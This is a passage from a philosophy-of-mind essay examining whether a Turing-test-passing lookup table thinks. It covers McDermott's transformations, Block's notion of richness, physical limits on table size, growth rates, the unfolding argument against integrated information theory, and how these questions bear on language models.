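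This second argument seems right, so a functionalist can't fault the lookup table merely because its states form a tree and never recur. Any fault must be in how the machine moves from state to state, and McDermott's five steps change that a great deal.

### What each step preserves

The clock's time limit doesn't rule out a mind, since people don't live forever either. But unrolling the loop removes the kind of reuse that the rewriting test detects. If we unroll the weather program for 20 turns and leave out the rows it could never reach, we get the merged tree with its 58 nodes. Someone who thinks a mind must use the same mechanism from one turn to the next should say that Bertha's program stops having a mind when the loop is unrolled.

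It would be hard to believe that the unrolled program doesn't think, since it still reads each remark, consults its stored information, draws conclusions and forms a reply. Suppose that surgeons gave Jones a new brain every night, built in advance to the same design, and copied the day's memories into it. Rewiring Monday's brain would not rewire Tuesday's, yet Jones would surely still think on Tuesday. The example suggests that reusing parts from one turn to the next is less important than the rewriting test made it appear. It doesn't show that a thinker could do without reuse altogether, because each of Jones's brains reuses its parts throughout the day.

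The third step multiplies the copies again. Whatever remark the judge types, the program still computes its reply with the same operations as before. The branches for all the other remarks do not run.

The fourth step is different. A compiler may replace an instruction to add 347 and 702 with an instruction to print 1,049, and the finished program will then do no addition when it runs. McDermott calls his transformations meaning-preserving, but in computing this means that the program gives the same outputs for the same inputs. An input-output functionalist would accept that as enough to preserve mental states, but other functionalists have no reason to think that mental states must survive a change just because the outputs do.

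Bertha's knowledge of her husband's name is a good test. Before the fourth step, one record in the knowledge base helps to cause her answer when someone asks what her husband is called, whom she married, or who Herb is. After that step, nothing in the machine has all those effects. McDermott acknowledges that we end up in "behaviorist heaven", where each fact about what the program believes amounts to an enormous but finite list of ways it would behave. He thinks behaviourism failed because nobody could complete such lists for real people, and that this obstacle disappears when a life has only finitely many possible courses. But functionalists also gave up behaviourism because they take beliefs to be causes of behaviour, and a complete list of what Bertha would say does not supply the cause.

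The timing of the replies shows the same difference. Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would become suspicious if she didn't. McDermott's table therefore has to store a delay with every reply. Bertha's program pauses because the calculation takes time, whereas the table machine pauses because someone stored a longer delay with "201", and it only counts milliseconds while the judge waits.

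McDermott fairly objects to one argument against the table, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's comparison with a person who has to look up square roots. He thinks it confuses the machine with a clerk inside it. Computers look up their next instruction all the time, at several levels at once, and nobody concludes that they cannot calculate. He adds that some state of the table may correspond to Bertha's remembering three arithmetic questions, but none corresponds to her remembering having looked up the answers. So the table, if it has a mind at all, would not have the mind of someone who cheats. These points are compatible with the fact that Bertha's program looks up instructions it uses in many different calculations, whereas the table looks up finished replies.

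Another difficulty is that the calculations in the fourth step may break McDermott's rule against acting out the conversations in advance. He says that his own table obeys the rule because the transformations are "perfectly mindless". But to fill in a branch, the compiler has to work out how Bertha's program would react to that remark with that knowledge, and the obvious way to do so is to run the program. If running it is enough for Bertha's mental states, as McDermott allows, then the compiler will produce many episodes of her thinking before the judge arrives. The mindlessness of the compiler's rules doesn't rule this out, since the laws that govern neurons are mindless too. His table would then be another recording, as Yudkowsky suspected of any table computed from a brain.

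### Richness

Block said little about the "richness" that his machine lacks, and he defended this with an analogy. We can reject a definition of life that would make paper clips alive, he argued, because we can be sure they aren't alive without having a theory of life.

The comparison is a fair defence of the verdict, but it doesn't help with intermediate cases. Block writes that intelligent processing has "at least a minimal degree" of richness, which suggests a scale with a threshold. Biologists who disagree about whether viruses are alive need to know more than that paper clips are not alive. Similarly, someone deciding whether a program that looks up half its replies and works out the other half is intelligent needs to know what richness is.

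The difference can't be the quantity of processing, because we could make the lookup table perform a billion multiplications before each reply and then ignore the results. Block's particle-tracking machine would do vastly more processing than you do, and he thought it arguably unintelligent too. He wondered whether all mindless machines that pass the test might run very simple processes on enormous memories, but the robot that works out your replies from a description of your psychology made him doubt it.

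A better proposal is that richness depends on how much of a reply's content comes from steps the machine takes while producing it. The lookup table takes four such steps: it finds the node, finds the remark, copies out the reply and moves the marker. None of them has anything to do with what the remark is about. The adding machine computes a series of intermediate results, each of which affects the answer. This proposal fits Block's suggestion that richness may involve general principles of problem solving, and it implies that richness would disappear at McDermott's fourth step. Richness also seems to come in degrees, because a compiler could do any proportion of the work beforehand.

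### Table size and growth

The number of stored replies is the most striking difference between a lookup table and a person. Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences. McDermott allows longer remarks and gets a tree with more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ nodes.

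Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a Turing test a lookup-table machine could pass in our universe. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which gives about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second of conversation multiplies the number of possibilities by about 100,000. If a machine filled the whole universe and stored one bit in each smallest volume that physicists consider meaningful, it could pass a test of up to 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add only 0.6 seconds. A machine that large would also take billions of years to fetch a reply. When Shieber allows for signal travel time, the limit falls to 26.9 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, it falls to 5.6 seconds.

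These results are a good reason to trust conversation as evidence, because something that talks sensibly for ten minutes is not a lookup table. Shieber argues more generally that a Turing test can reveal whether a machine meets conditions on intelligence that go beyond its behaviour. But the results concern what can exist, whereas Block was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. He added that physics might permit infinitely divisible matter somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head.

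In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque makes a related case with a much simpler task than conversation. He replaces Searle's Chinese room with a room where a man who cannot add must produce the sums of lists of numbers by following a book. If each list contains twenty ten-digit numbers, there are (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, far more than the particles in the observable universe, so no book could contain all the answers. A book that works must give a method, and a man who has learned the method has learned to add, whatever he thinks he is doing. Levesque concludes that even this simple behaviour requires the appropriate mental qualities.

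The example explains why size and generality go together in practice. A small machine with a large range of correct answers has to use the same parts for many of them. But the problem with a lookup table need not be its size, since the three-turn weather tree has only 13 nodes and works in the same way as a tree that would fill the universe.

Growth rate looks like a more promising basis for a difference in kind than size does. For *n* turns, the full umbrella tree needs (3ⁿ − 1)/2 nodes, which grows exponentially. The merged tree needs 3*n* − 2 nodes, which grows linearly, and the program needs three rows for any number of turns. Mathematicians treat these growth rates as different classes. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), looks to this sort of growth for a principled difference between a lookup table and a program that converses efficiently.

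Block had already considered a version of this idea. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the constant threat of exponential explosion, and Daniel Dennett suggested that Block add this to his definition, making intelligence the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that averts the explosion. Block replied that if "averts" means postponing the explosion long enough for practical purposes, a lookup table might qualify, given clever enough ways of saving space or favorable enough physics. If it means never leading to an explosion, people might not qualify, since our methods may only work well enough for problems of the size we meet. He also pointed out that accepting the addition would concede his main claim, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside.

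The dilemma is effective against growth as a definition. A simpler problem is also that a single machine has a size but no rate of growth. Only a family of machines for longer and longer conversations has one, and any particular machine belongs to many families. The umbrella program belongs naturally with programs that never get bigger because the same three rows would go on working at the next turn. We could observe this reuse of its parts without mentioning growth.

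### Gradual series and differences of kind

McDermott argues twice from the absence of a boundary. He finds no point at which a delay between recording a reply and delivering it becomes long enough to matter, and no point at which his transformations destroy Bertha's mind. Arguments of this form prove less than they seem to, because a series of tiny steps can end in a difference of kind. If we flatten a circle into narrower and narrower ellipses, every ellipse encloses an area, but the straight line at the end of the process encloses none.

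McDermott's fourth step could end the same way. A compiler might do the calculations for one branch, then another, or do the first part of every calculation and leave the rest for later. At each stage, a little less of Bertha's reasoning takes place during the conversation, until none does in the finished table.

However, reaching zero doesn't always matter. Changing a reply in a machine with 20 copies of the umbrella rows affects no later answers. In a machine with ten copies that each serve for two turns, it can affect one later answer. The difference between none and one is sharp, but nobody would think it made the second machine a different kind of thing. To show that a difference of kind is important, we need an independent reason to care about what has fallen to zero. Functionalists have such a reason to care about reasoning, because they define beliefs partly by the conclusions they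 lead to. They have a weaker reason to care whether two successive conclusions came from the same piece of hardware.

In asking when the mind disappeared, McDermott also assumes that it must go all at once. If a student can derive some theorems but only recite others, we say that he understands the subject to some extent. If a compiler had done half of Bertha's thinking in advance, we could describe the resulting program in the same way. Belief and understanding seem able to fade by degrees. A pain that only half exists is harder to imagine, but McDermott excluded experience from his argument.

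So someone who denies that the table thinks has to say what was diminishing from step to step, even if he can't name the step at which thought ended. If it was the working-out of replies, his objection differs somewhat from Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's original one. They objected that the machine's profile at one time doesn't produce its profile at a later time. If we take a program's profile to be the instructions it is currently using, that is already true of the unrolled program, which works out every reply.

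### Unfolded networks

A similar dispute has arisen over integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts causally constrain one another as a unified whole. The theory implies that a network with feedback may have a great deal of consciousness, while a network whose signals only travel forwards from input to output has none. Adrien Doerig and colleagues replied in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that we can unfold a feedback network into a purely forward one by adding a layer of units for each moment of the original's activity. For any limited period, the new network will turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so the two networks would make the same reports about their experiences. Doerig and colleagues conclude that no experiment could support the theory's claim that only one of them is conscious, and that theories of this sort are either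 false or untestable.

Integrated information theory bases consciousness on a system's physical causal structure, so two computers running the same program could differ in consciousness because they are wired differently. The theory is therefore not a form of functionalism, and functionalists who used it against the lookup tree would have to give up the idea that filling the right role is enough for consciousness.

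Unfolding a network is much like unrolling a loop. The unfolded network uses each layer once, but each layer still works on the results of the one before, so a good deal of processing connects input to output. It therefore corresponds to McDermott's second step, well before the finished replies go in. The argument is also about evidence, since it shows that behaviour alone can't tell us which of two such systems is conscious. But functionalists who deny that the lookup tree has beliefs already accept that its behaviour is perfect. They base their case on what belief is and on how the tree works inside.

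### Language models

Philosophers have begun to ask similar questions about language models, the networks behind current chatbots. A model's weights are numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. To produce text, the model uses the whole transcript so far to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the transcript and repeats. The transcript does the same job as the string-searcher's record of the conversation. The weights are more like the hundred one-digit sums, since the model uses them for every piece of text. They don't contain a finished reply for each transcript, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible transcripts of just 1,000 pieces.

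Most systems also cache results that the network calculated for earlier parts of the transcript and will need again. A system could instead recalculate them from the transcript, and apart from small rounding errors it would produce the same text. With the cache, the network's earlier internal states persist and help to cause its later ones, whereas without it only the words persist and the network has to recreate those states before it can continue. If thought required each internal state to be caused by the earlier one rather than by a reconstruction of it, then whether a model met the requirement could depend on whether an engineer had decided to save memory by discarding the cache. Pelczar would regard this as irrelevant, because he thinks that only input-output properties matter. He says nobody can yet judge that existing models are cognitive agents, but that we should consider the possibility.

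Erik Hoel draws a more negative conclusion in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025). He argues that some systems, such as lookup tables, have the same inputs and outputs as a language model but could not count as conscious under any testable and non-trivial theory, and that today's models are too similar to those systems to be conscious either. Hoel thinks continual learning would make the difference, because a system that learns keeps changing as it is used, whereas a model's weights do not. His argument concerns consciousness, and it doesn't show that a model's earlier states fail to affect its later ones. If someone tells a model that it is raining, the weights stay the same, but the transcript changes, and so do the values the network calculates from it and the answer it will give about the umbrella.
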